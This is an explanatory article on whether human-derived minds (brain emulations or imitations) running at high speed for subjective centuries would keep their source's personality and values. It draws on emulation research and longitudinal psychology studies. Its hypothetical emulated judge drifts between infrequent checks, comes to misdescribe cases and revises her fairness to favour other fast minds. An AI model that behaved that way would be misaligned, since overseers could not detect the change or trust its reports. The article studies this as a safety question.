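# Value and personality drift in humanlike minds over very long subjective durations

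## What is a human-derived mind that runs for centuries, and why might people trust it?

A human-derived mind is a computer system that thinks and acts as one particular person would, because its makers either copied that person's brain or trained the system on human behaviour. Software can run faster than a brain, so on suitable hardware such a mind could experience centuries while a few months pass for everyone else. Some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI have proposed copying trusted people and giving the copies work that is too long or too urgent for biological humans. The case for this plan depends largely on whether a copy would still have, after several centuries, the character that made people trust the original. No human has lived much beyond 120 years and nobody has emulated a human brain, so every answer extrapolates from shorter lives and simpler systems.

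### Emulations and imitations

The source of such a mind is the human being it derives from. An emulation is a computer model of the source's brain, detailed enough to think and act as the source would. An imitation is a system trained on human behaviour to produce what a person would say or do, without copying a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the whole field, counts a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report calls a model that only matches the outputs a simulation, and imitations fit that definition.

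Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. This may hardly matter in a short conversation, but a mind in its third century would spend nearly all its time in situations that no record of the original person's life covers.

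Engineers might also build something in between, by using the output of a finished emulation to train a neural network that needs less computing power. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, offers a guess that this would work for a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but expresses much less confidence that it would capture how someone's thoughts and beliefs evolve over months or years.

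Human emulation is still far off. Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress only in small animals, and the largest brain that researchers have modelled whole from its own wiring is the fruit fly's. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that steers a virtual body to walk to food, groom itself and eat. The model largely lacks learning and hormones. The company's head of engineering acknowledged in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that it is not a full copy of a fly, and a rival team got a virtual fly to walk using a worm's wiring, so the software that links brain to body may produce much of the behaviour. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* presented the largest brain map to date, a male fly's complete central nervous system, which has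 over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon had it playing video games. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that none of this amounts to an uploaded fly, because the map includes the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Larger simulations, such as the mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, are not copies of any one animal's mind. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. According to the memo, very capable AI could shorten the remaining work to about a year.

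### Subjective time

Subjective time is time as the running mind counts it. It equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up, which is how many times faster the mind runs than a biological brain.

| Speed-up | Subjective time in one calendar week | Calendar time for one subjective century |
|---|---|---|
| 1/120 | 1.4 hours | 12,000 years |
| 1 | 1 week | 100 years |
| 5 | 5 weeks | 20 years |
| 100 | 1.9 years | 1 year |
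| 1,000 | 19 years | 37 days |
| 10,000 | 192 years | 3.7 days |

Only the speed in the slowest row has been reached at human scale. In 2024 a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons, about as many as a human brain has, ran on 14,000 graphics chips at roughly 1/120 of real time. The speed-up of 5 is the memo's estimated ceiling for current chips and the links between them. A detailed brain model has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish and exchange results before the next update starts. That leaves 100 microseconds per update at real time and 20 at five times real time. A speed-up of 10 is out of reach because it leaves only 10 microseconds, and the computing alone takes about 11 on 20,000 chips. A speed-up of 100 leaves one microsecond, about as long as one message takes to cross the network and return.

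A speed-up of 1,000 would therefore need a different sort of machine or a much simpler model of the neuron. AISafety.info's *What safety problems are associated with whole brain emulation?* nonetheless treats thousands of times human speed as possible. The ceiling does not apply to imitations, since a language model has no neurons to update every 0.1 milliseconds. Even at five times human speed, an emulation would experience a century in twenty years, which is within the working life of the people who started it. At the memo's price of $40,000 per hour of running time, that century would cost about $7 billion.

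High speed also means that a mind lives for a long time between checks by a human overseer. If a mind runs at a speed-up of 1,000 and its overseer meets it every Monday morning, it lives about 19 years between meetings. If she checks on it every working day instead, it still lives about 22 months during the sixteen hours she is away overnight.

### The trust argument

The memo describes copying trusted individuals, and running them fast through a critical period in the development of AI, as the most commonly proposed use of emulation. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

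1. People have good grounds for trusting a certain person, and those grounds lie in her traits and values.
2. A copy of her begins with the same traits and values.
3. So people have the same grounds for trusting the copy.

People might trust an emulation because it would directly inherit its source's way of thinking, as AISafety.info notes, and perhaps human motivations too. The builders of an AI designed from scratch have to give it good motivations themselves.

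However, the argument supports trusting the copy only at the moment it starts to run. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, the writer Holden Karnofsky imagines the first few tens of thousands of digital people. Each begins by thinking just like the person it came from, and then their experiences and styles of thought diverge. The argument's three steps don't rule out this divergence or limit how far it goes. To reach the conclusion people want, that the copy deserves trust after a century of work, the argument must also assume that for as long as the copy runs, it keeps the traits and values for which people trusted its source, or changes them only in ways the source would accept.

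People rely on a premise like this whenever they trust each other. They seldom state it, and they don't need to, because a career lasts about forty years, friends and colleagues meet often enough to notice when somebody changes, and everyone ages at the same rate. None of these conditions holds for a fast mind, so the premise needs separate support.

The other steps have critics too. The memo's author doubts that a human being deserves more trust than an AI system, because developers can look inside an AI and test it far more thoroughly than they can any person. The author adds that even a perfect emulation's trustworthiness might not persist in circumstances so unlike those in which the original person earned her reputation.

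Even if a copy begins with the same traits and values, it may not change with experience as the original would. A brain has a state (its wiring and the strength of its connections) and rules for how experience alters that state, a process neuroscientists call plasticity. A copy could have the right state and the wrong rules, and the memo makes a good case that this is the likelier error. The rules by which neurons fire from one instant to the next are well understood and seem robust, since patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. Much less is known about the rules of learning, which seem delicate. Common antidepressants alter emotional processing, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might pass every interview on its first day and then slowly become someone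 else, much as a person can after years on a drug. Knowledge of human character would not predict this change, because the cause would be an engineering mistake.

Present research does little to settle this. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave the preservation of personality out of their survey, and their scale for how fully a model represents learning stops at "years". The survey's summary page lists what a minimal brain emulation must have: nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, at least a simple model of each neuron, and a time resolution fine enough for neurons' electrical spikes. The list does not include plasticity. A model without plasticity could not drift by learning, but it could not form new memories either, and according to the memo its behaviour would probably stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. To do useful work for a century,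 a mind must be able to change with experience.

### Traits, values and three outcomes

A trait is a lasting tendency of thought, feeling or behaviour, such as conscientiousness. A value is what a mind treats as worth pursuing or as binding on it. Either can change without the other. A person may grow more irritable with age but remain as committed to honesty as ever, or change their politics completely but stay even-tempered. Drift is cumulative change in traits or values away from those of the source. It can be for better or worse, so a mind that becomes kinder than its source has also drifted.

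Suppose an operator emulates a judge known for her patience and fairness, and runs the emulation for three subjective centuries. The emulated judge might break down, losing track of her cases, repeating herself or becoming delusional. The memo's author thinks an emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane" from the start, and a mind that starts out well could become so later. Breakdown would ruin the project, though an overseer would have a fair chance of noticing it.

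Gradual drift is harder to catch. In this case the judge's rulings remain lucid and learned, and each year's work looks much like the previous year's. Yet by the end she regards the slow humans who appear before her as something like children, a view that would have appalled her on the day of her scan. Tests of competence will not reveal the change, because her competence is intact.

Change can also be endorsed, meaning that the earlier self would accept it if shown how and why it came about. The judge may have given up her support for long prison sentences after two hundred years of reading about their effects. This could take her as far from the source as in the previous case, but the change came about differently, and the judge of the first day would respond to it differently. An operator who kept a saved state, a stored copy of the mind at one moment, could in principle start it up and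 ask whether it accepts the change. The operator could also use the saved state for a reset, replacing the running mind with a fresh copy, but this throws out whatever the mind has learned along with whatever has gone wrong.

### What might change such a mind

Time alone may change a mind's values and personality, because people's traits shift over an ordinary adult life and small shifts can add up over centuries. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would also be isolated, since a friend's one-minute pause before answering would feel like almost 17 hours. A mind with no cells to decay might still age, if long experience itself makes a brain more rigid. Changing or losing its body would take away hormones, hunger and a familiar face, any of which may help keep a personality stable. AISafety.info warns that a very fast mind could amass a great deal of power, which has tended to corrupt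 humans. Living among copies of itself could also change a mind's values, because the copies would share its blind spots and set its standards of normal conduct.

Nobody can run experiments on drift in an emulation, so the evidence has to come mostly from people. That evidence should carry over to a faithful emulation, which has the same causal workings as a brain. If solitude or high office changes people through those workings, it should change the emulation too. The inference is weaker for an imitation, which has learned the outward pattern of human behaviour and may depart from it for reasons that have no human counterpart, so tests on language models are more informative about imitations.

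A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human brain would experience more subjective time than the longest human life in about 44 days. Human data is an imperfect guide even to the time before that point, because every person psychologists have studied had an ageing body, expected to die, and lived among others who aged at the same pace. Beyond that point there are no human cases, so predictions have to extrapolate from curves fitted to decades of data, and two curves that agree closely over sixty years can be very far apart at six hundred.

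## How much does personality change over a human lifetime?

An adult's personality changes so little in a single year that questionnaires can barely detect it, but over fifty years most people change noticeably in several respects. The longest study of this change spans 63 years, which a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would experience in about 23 days.

### Five traits and three measures of change

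Most researchers describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five. Openness is an appetite for variety and new experience. Conscientiousness covers diligence, self-control and respect for rules. Extraversion covers liveliness and sociability, and agreeableness covers altruism and consideration for others. Neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and other unpleasant moods, and researchers sometimes score it in reverse as emotional stability. Scores usually come from questionnaires people fill in about themselves, though some studies ask teachers, spouses or friends.

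Psychologists measure change in a trait in three main ways. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's positions on the trait at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same place in the group, and 0 if earlier places don't predict later ones. Mean-level change is the shift in the group's average, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Someone who starts at the average and rises half a standard deviation overtakes about 19 per cent of the group. Within-person change is the difference between one person's scores at the two times.

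These measures can give very different answers. If everyone in a school class becomes more conscientious by the same amount, rank-order stability is perfect even though every pupil has changed. If half the class becomes more conscientious and the other half becomes less so by the same amount, the average stays the same. Anyone deciding whether to trust a particular copied person would most want to know about change within individuals, which researchers report least often.

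### How the average shifts with age

Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality stability and change*, pooled studies published since 2005 that had tested the same people more than once. They had data on 242,542 people for mean-level change and 178,503 for rank-order stability. On average, people mature, with agreeableness rising in young adulthood, conscientiousness rising until middle age, and neuroticism falling throughout adult life. Extraversion changes least. Over adult life, the averages for many traits move by more than one standard deviation, though these totals are slightly smaller than earlier estimates.

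Researchers get totals like these by adding up the changes that short studies measured at successive ages. An earlier synthesis, *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), put the gain in conscientiousness and emotional stability at about one standard deviation between the ages of 20 and 70, but most of its studies lasted less than ten years. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects in *The black box of meta analysis personality change* (2019), a post on his blog Replication Index, that pooling can make unreliable studies look solid. The totals would also be wrong if people tend to return to a personal set point, because part of each decade's gains would then fade in the next.

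In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) checked this against a single group of people. In 1960, Project Talent gave a personality questionnaire to more than 440,000 American high-school students, and fifty years later its staff traced a random sample of them. The 1,795 people with complete scores were on average 16 at the first test and 67 at the second. Across ten scales, the average shift was 0.63 standard deviations, mostly towards maturity. Calmness rose by 1.07 standard deviations. Scores for working efficiently and accepting responsibility rose by 1.34, after the researchers adjusted for using a shorter questionnaire the second time. The gains therefore accumulated, which counts against a strong set point.

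The most recent estimates come from *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (2026). Wright, Krämer and colleagues combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands to estimate the average level of each trait at every age from 15 to 90.

| Trait | Net change from 15 to 90 (standard deviations) | Sum of all yearly shifts, up or down |
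|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.78 | 1.29 |
| Openness | −0.54 | 1.58 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.48 | 1.91 |
| Neuroticism | −0.40 | 1.43 |
| Agreeableness | +0.22 | 1.48 |

The right-hand column probably overstates the movement, because random errors in the yearly averages add to the sum and never cancel. The net figures are more reliable, and they are modest for 75 years. Extraversion changes most in these figures but least in the meta-analysis by Bleidorn and colleagues, possibly because questionnaires differ in which of its two parts they emphasise. The 2006 synthesis found that assertiveness rises in young adulthood, while the livelier, more sociable side of extraversion declines in old age.

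Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. The respondents rated the five traits as more stable than almost everything else on the list, including self-esteem and life satisfaction, although those two change about as much as the traits do. If the public shares this bias, people will tend to underestimate how much a copied person will change.

### How well people keep their place

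*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) was the standard reference on rank-order stability for two decades. It reports average correlations, over an interval of about seven years, of .31 in childhood, .54 in the college years, .64 at age 30 and .74 between 50 and 70. Those figures would make a sixty-year-old noticeably safer to copy than a thirty-year-old, but Bleidorn and colleagues, using newer data, found that stability rises through early life and hardly at all after 25, which removes most of that advantage. *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five Across the Life Span* (Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues, 2022) describes a further dispute about whether stability falls in old age.

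Few studies have followed people for decades, and their results look contradictory at first.

| People | Age at first and last test | Years between | Range of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish pupils | 14 and 77 | 63 | −.14 to .12 |
| US high-school students | 16 and 67 | 50 | .09 to .34 |
| Harvard alumni | 22 and 67 | 45 | .19 to .38 |
| Hawaiian pupils | 6–12, then middle age | about 40 | .00 to .29 |
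| Middle-aged men | 47 and 77 | 30 | .28 to .74 |
| US adults of mixed ages | varied | 20 | .72 to .85 |

The Scottish result comes from *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016). The sample began as 1,208 children born on six days of 1936. In 1950 teachers rated each child on six characteristics, such as perseverance and stability of moods, with a single five-point question for each. By 2012 a third of the sample had died. The researchers invited the 635 people they could still reach in Britain, and 174 agreed to rate themselves on the same six questions and to have a friend or relative rate them too. None of the six characteristics showed a significant positive correlation between the ages of 14 and 77.

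The same paper gives figures for several of the other groups. The Harvard results, originally from *The big five personality traits and the life course* (1999), were .20 for neuroticism, .19 for extraversion and .38 for openness. The middle-aged men were the 99, out of an original 281, who completed a clinical personality questionnaire in 1947 and again in 1977. The American adults took part in Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that tested people three times, about ten years apart. Schimmack analysed it in Replication Index's *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019).

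### Why the long studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from how old the participants were when each study started. Personality changes fastest in childhood and adolescence, and studies that start in those years report the lowest correlations. Correlations also tend to shrink as the interval between measurements grows.

A change of rater lowers the figure further. At 77, the Scottish participants' ratings of themselves correlated only .26 to .48 with ratings made at the same time by people who knew them well. If the teachers of 1950 had agreed with their pupils about equally well, at around .4, a true 63-year stability of .3 would produce an observed correlation of only .4 × .3 = .12, the highest that Harris and colleagues found. In Hawaii, teachers' ratings of children's agreeableness correlated .08 with the same people's ratings of themselves as adults and .19 with interviewers'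 ratings of them.

The Scottish study was also small. The margin of error around its highest correlation runs from −.03 to .27, which includes the average of .23 for the American students. When the researchers combined the two sets of ratings made at age 77 and adjusted for how each kind of rater tends to score people, they estimated a stability of .26 for moods and .22 for conscientiousness, though this relied on strong assumptions. The two studies are therefore compatible with a low but real stability from adolescence to old age. Damian and colleagues argue that the different raters and the use of only six questions could explain the Scottish result without a total loss of character.

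Even with a single rater, measurement error makes people look less stable than they are. Someone may misread a question or answer in a bad mood, and this noise shuffles people's positions even if nobody has changed. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. A test's reliability is the correlation between two sittings so close together that the trait itself can hardly have moved. For the tidiness scale in Project Talent the observed 50-year correlation was .30. The reliabilities, from 38 people who took the tests twice in two weeks, were .88 for the long questionnaire and .80 for the short one:

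.30 ÷ √(.88 × .80) = .30 ÷ .84 = .36

Damian and colleagues' correction raises the average stability across all ten scales from .23 to .31. This is a modest increase, and 38 people is a small sample for estimating reliability.

With three waves of testing, an analyst can estimate reliability from the correlations. If change accumulates, the true correlation over twenty years equals the product of the two true ten-year correlations. Noise makes the product of the observed ten-year correlations fall short of the observed twenty-year correlation, and the analyst can calculate the amount of noise from the shortfall. For neuroticism in MIDUS, this gives a reliability of .78 × .80 ÷ .72 = .87 and a true 20-year stability of .72 ÷ .87 = .83. The stability estimates for the other four traits range from .84 to .92. These estimates may be too high, because if part of a trait never changes, the method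 treats it as noise and overcorrects. The psychologist James Conley, whose 1984 estimates were somewhat lower, suggested in a reply to Schimmack that answering the same questionnaire repeatedly also inflates the result.

Drop-out is harder to correct for. The Scots who came back at 77 had been more intelligent and more dependable as children than those who didn't, and the Americans who returned had been slightly calmer and more responsible at 16. Both teams adjusted statistically for the missing people and got nearly the same correlations. But such methods can adjust only for differences the researchers had recorded, so they would not correct for people leaving because their personality had changed.

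An emulation's source would presumably be a trusted adult, so the studies that begin in adulthood are the most relevant. Operators would choose sources for being exceptional, and exceptional people tend to become less so with time. Suppose the emulated judge starts two standard deviations above average in agreeableness, the trait nearest to her patience. The estimated correlation for agreeableness in MIDUS is .88 over twenty years, so people like her would on average end up 1.76 standard deviations above their peers, and about one in eighteen would fall below 1. The expected decline would be larger if the source were a new graduate. Replication Index reports an error-corrected correlation of .61 for agreeableness between the end of college and age 40, so graduates who started at 2 would on average fall to about 1.2.

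### Change within individuals

Group figures don't show how many people really change. Damian and colleagues counted a person as changed on a scale only if the gap between their two scores was too large to blame on measurement error. About 5 per cent of people who hadn't changed would meet this standard by chance. On a typical scale, 40 per cent of the former students had changed, ranging from 21 per cent for leadership to 61 per cent for responsible work. Almost everyone, 98 per cent, had changed on at least one of the ten scales, while chance alone could account for no more than about 40 per cent. About 59 per cent had changed on four or more.

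They also compared each person's profile, meaning which of her traits were high or low relative to the others. Profiles at 16 and 67 correlated at .37 on average, but strangers paired at random correlated at .25, because most people have rather similar profiles. With the typical profile subtracted, the correlation was .17, against .01 for strangers. Individual correlations ranged from −.80 to .97, so a few people had kept almost exactly the pattern they had at school, and others had nearly reversed it. Adults change more slowly. In an earlier study of twins aged 34 to 46, the distinctive part of the profile correlated at .76 over five-year intervals.

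### Life events, treatment and illness

Life events such as marriage or a first job have small measured effects on personality. They could change someone's character because a new role rewards certain behaviour, which can become a habit and spread to other situations. *Life Events and Personality Change* (Bühler, Orth and colleagues, 2023) pooled 44 studies with 121,187 participants and found reliable but modest effects, which were larger for work events than for romantic ones. *Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven large surveys of 196,256 people and also found only small effects.

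Oeltjen and Kandler (2026), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, compared four reviews of this research, including both of these, and found no effect that appeared in all four. Only five effects appeared in at least three reviews: starting work was linked to higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism, divorce to higher openness and agreeableness, and a new relationship to higher extraversion. In their own study of 623 people over four years, the effects varied with age, gender, how the person saw the event, and whether the ratings came from the person or an acquaintance. Small average effects may therefore hide larger changes in opposite directions. Older studies could easily have missed this, since two-thirds of the studies Bühler and colleagues pooled had no comparison group and all the pooled studies relied on self-reports.

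Repeated events matter more for a mind that runs for centuries than for a human. Oeltjen and Kandler cite early evidence that an event's effects on personality grow when it happens again, though some events affect life satisfaction less the second time. An emulation could change careers thirty times, compared with perhaps three for a human, and nobody knows whether the later changes would still affect its personality.

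Deliberate effort can also change traits, though Wright and colleagues call the evidence from targeted interventions promising but preliminary. Therapists can check whether a patient has really changed by using the test of reliable change that Damian and colleagues applied, which its inventors designed mainly for judging therapy.

Dementia can alter personality by destroying brain tissue, so Harris and colleagues excluded three participants who reported a diagnosis. Including them barely changed the results, but three people are too few to estimate the size of the disease's effect. The study's stability figures describe people without diagnosed dementia, and we can infer little from them about a mind whose physical substrate is failing.

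### The very old

Evidence is scarcer at the oldest ages, where it would be most informative. *Hierarchical linear modeling analyses of the NEO-PI-R scales in the Baltimore Longitudinal Study of Aging* (2005) followed 1,944 adults. Neuroticism fell until about 80 and conscientiousness rose until about 70. Extraversion held steady before declining, openness fell and agreeableness rose. Oeltjen and Kandler describe the general trend towards maturity as reversing in old age. People often lose health, independence and friends at the same time, so these studies cannot easily separate the effect of having lived a long time from that of an ageing body.

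There is almost no data on personality change after age 95. The surveys that Wright and colleagues combined include people as old as 111, but so few that the researchers grouped everyone over 95 together. The very old are also unrepresentative, because personality affects who survives. Among the Scottish children, each extra standard deviation of dependability at 14 went with a 23 per cent lower risk of dying at any given time up to age 66. This selection would not apply to emulations, so a copy of a reckless person could run for as long as a copy of a careful one.

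## Are values and moral character as stable as personality traits?

Adults' values and political attitudes are about as stable as their personality traits, at least over the ten or twenty years for which researchers have compared them. The stability of moral character is harder to judge, because researchers in long-running studies have mostly asked people to describe their own honesty instead of observing their behavior.

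### What trait questionnaires leave out

Anyone choosing a person to emulate would presumably look for honesty, a record of keeping promises, concern for others and a willingness to be corrected. Among the Big Five traits, agreeableness comes close to concern for others, but none covers honesty directly, so some psychologists add a sixth, called honesty-humility or honesty/propriety. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) measures this trait with a scale whose items cover misrepresenting the facts and taking other people's things. Other items cover bad manners and risk-taking, so a polite and cautious person can score well without being unusually truthful.

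One widely used questionnaire does ask whether people always keep their promises. People score higher on its Social Desirability scale if they say they do, or if they say they have never cheated at a game or said anything nasty about anyone. A high score could mean that someone behaves very well or that they want to appear to. Hatemi and Verhulst (2015), in *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits*, gave the questionnaire to thousands of Australians. Respondents' positions on the scale were quite stable over ten years (.79), but this shows only that they kept describing themselves in the same way.

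Personality measures capture willingness to be corrected least well. The nearest item in the openness questionnaire that Hatemi and Verhulst gave to teenagers is "I'm pretty set in my ways", and it was more weakly related to overall openness than any other item. Most of the other items concern art, imagination and abstract ideas, so a judge who loves poetry and theory could score very high on openness even if they never reversed one of their own rulings.

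### Schwartz's ten values

Questionnaires about values fill part of this gap. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values, which fall into four groups:

- self-transcendence: universalism (care for all people and for nature) and benevolence (care for those close by)
- self-enhancement: power and achievement
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition
- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism

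Self-transcendence conflicts with self-enhancement, and conservation with openness to change. Most people approve of nearly all ten values, so researchers look mainly at how a person ranks them. The most worrying change in a trusted emulation would be if it came to value power more and universalism and benevolence less.

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, tested 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability averaged .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four. The researchers also compared how each person ordered the ten values from one test to the next. For three-quarters of the group, the two orderings correlated above .45 over the first interval and above .61 over the second. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed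 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their priorities highly stable, except that women's conservation values became less stable after 50.

Other results suggest that values are less stable. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports average correlations from earlier research between repeated measurements of people's values: .75 over six weeks and .56 over one to two years. The six-week correlation is below 1 mostly because of measurement noise. Correcting for that noise raises the .56 to a true stability of about .75, which is still low for such a short interval. However, the studies behind the .56 also documented the effects of upheavals such as migration and raising children, so they may not represent ordinary years.

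### Values and traits in the same people

Comparisons between separate studies are risky because the samples and questionnaires differ. Three studies avoid this problem by measuring both values and traits in the same people.

| People | Years between tests | Values or attitudes | Traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 3 | .54 to .75 | .68 to .84 |
| Australian adults | about 10 | .82 to .84 | .73 to .80 |
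| Engaged couples, first tested in the 1930s | 20 | .32 to .60 | .45 to .61 |

The figures can be compared within each row but not between rows, because only the Australian figures come from a model that removes much of the measurement error. Values are slightly less stable than traits in the first row, slightly more stable in the second, and about as stable or a little less so in the third.

The American figures come from Thalmayer and colleagues, who started with 864 people and measured values that set self-interest against the good of a wider community. Honesty/propriety was the least stable of their six traits, with a correlation of .68. Much of the gap between that and a perfect correlation is probably measurement noise, because the correlation was already only .76 after one year. With a longer questionnaire, honesty-humility correlated .80 over two years among 214 Australians in their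 twenties, compared with .75 for agreeableness and .74 for conscientiousness.

Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reanalyses a study of couples by the psychologist Lowell Kelly. Religious values were the most stable, at .60 over twenty years, and social values the least, at .32. The questionnaire used "social" to mean love of other people, so this is the value closest to the concern for others that would make people trust a source. After correcting for noise, the reanalysis estimates stability over ten years at .67 for social values and .89 for religious values. This is one small piece of evidence, from couples who lived through the Second World War, but it is a reason not to assume that the qualities people most want to preserve are the most stable.

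Hatemi and Verhulst's Australian study, the largest of the three, used data from 7,610 twins and siblings who answered questions in 1980, 5,904 of whom answered again about ten years later. Religious attitudes and views on matters such as abortion and divorce were at least as stable as the personality traits, even though almost half the sample had since changed their marital status, had children, and changed jobs or education. Support for particular parties seems less stable. Satherley, Osborne and Sibley report five-year correlations of .51 to .77 in *Stability and change in New Zealanders’ political party support*.

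Hatemi and Verhulst also tested whether changes in personality lead to changes in attitudes, and found almost no evidence that they do. A one-standard-deviation rise in psychoticism, a trait that combines tough-mindedness with impulsiveness, was associated with a shift of only about 0.07 standard deviations towards conservative attitudes. An operator therefore couldn't infer from an emulation's stable personality that its attitudes had stayed the same, and would have to test them separately.

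### Which way people's values move

On average, adults' values seem to become less selfish. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels, one lasting 18 years and the other 26. Self-transcendence and conservation rose with age and self-enhancement fell, with all the values changing up to the age of 40. Thalmayer and colleagues found a similar but slow trend. At the rate they measured, belief in unmitigated self-interest would take about 52 years to fall by one standard deviation.

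The trend is not universal. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu's summary, the New Zealand study found that older people rated self-transcendence higher than younger people did, but individuals' ratings fell over the three years. It is easy to mistake differences between generations for effects of age. American adults rated themselves higher on honesty/propriety as they got older, but ratings by people who knew them showed no statistically reliable rise. *Structure, stability, and mean-level change in adolescent HEXACO personality* (2025) found that average honesty-humility fell during adolescence.

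### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its proponents have treated these as deep-seated predispositions that give rise to political views, so they ought to be very stable. A 2016 study of Australian twins by Kevin Smith and colleagues found that they were neither stable nor heritable. According to a reply on The Righteous Mind, the website of a book by the theory's co-founder Jonathan Haidt, the researchers improvised a very short questionnaire for the first test and used a better one two years later. If the first questionnaire was as poor as described, comparing the two sets of results can't show whether the concerns are stable.

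Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape person's morals* describes a later project that did not rely on that one sample. Researchers tested more than a thousand Americans from a national election survey, over 400 Australians and several hundred online volunteers. Political attitudes were more stable than moral foundations, though some of that difference could come from noisier moral questions. Politics also predicted people's later moral answers, but their moral answers did not predict their later politics. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* cites an experiment in which people judged five dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. When they judged the same dilemmas again at least eight days later, their average answers correlated only .66 with their first ones, though moral character is unlikely to change that much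 in so short a time.

If the political result is right, though, an emulation's moral principles could change to match its loyalties. A judge who came to identify with other fast minds might revise her idea of fairness to suit them, while believing all along that she was acting on principle.

### How far conduct depends on circumstances

A person can keep her values and still behave differently when her situation changes. Hatemi and Verhulst cite research in which even trivial differences between situations made people's traits much less consistent. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that economic growth and unemployment also affected how Dutch adults rated their values. Thalmayer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis covering 14 countries, in which traits and values were less closely related where people faced greater financial, ecological and social threats.

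The judge earned her reputation while working in a courtroom with colleagues, a higher court that could review her rulings, and a professional name to protect. If her good conduct depended partly on those surroundings, copying her brain alone would not reproduce that part of it.

Dishonesty might also grow in small steps. Suppose the emulated judge leaves an awkward precedent out of one summary to save time. The second omission may come more easily, and after some decades she may misdescribe cases without hesitation. Questionnaires could miss this, because she might still agree that she "sticks to the rules" as her idea of the rules became looser. If lapses build on one another, the number of temptations matters as well as the number of years, and three centuries of work would bring far more temptations than a human career. Habits of honesty could also strengthen with practice, and retest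 correlations cannot show which effect would be stronger.

### The end of history illusion

There is some evidence that a prospective source, if asked, would underestimate how much she will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, asking some how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. This held for personality, preferences and, in a sample of 2,717, Schwartz's values. The gap in values narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

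Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories of themselves. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by comparing their personality results with ten-year retests from MIDUS. On a measure where 1 means no change, real change was .52, remembered change .51 and predicted change .65. They had no such check for values.

One statistical objection is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction, which would make their present scores a sensible forecast. To address this, the team asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The predicted change was still smaller than the reported change.

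Noise inflates measured change more than predicted change, because a person rates herself now and predicts her future rating in the same mood. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured all three kinds of change in the same young adults, 155 over a year and 203 over four months. Predictions fell short of actual change by 0.72 standard deviations on average. The only exception was a ten-item personality test, which was more reliable than the five-item version (.92 against .80 over two weeks), as one would expect if noise explains part of the effect. Predicted change was also smaller than remembered change, by 0.18 standard deviations. People make both of those judgments in a single sitting, so this comparison largely avoids the noise problem, and it suggests that the illusion is real but small.

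Researchers have also argued over whether the illusion extends to life satisfaction. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, found in MIDUS that people underestimated how far their satisfaction would move in either direction. In their reply, *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) found the same among 2,390 people, who on average predicted a change of 0.82 points on an eleven-point scale and changed by 0.97. But only 36 per cent had expected too little change, while 38 per cent were accurate and 26 per cent had expected too much. When Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people had on average expected too much improvement. The two teams largely agree on the data but disagree about whether an illusion has to affect most people and whether direction matters.

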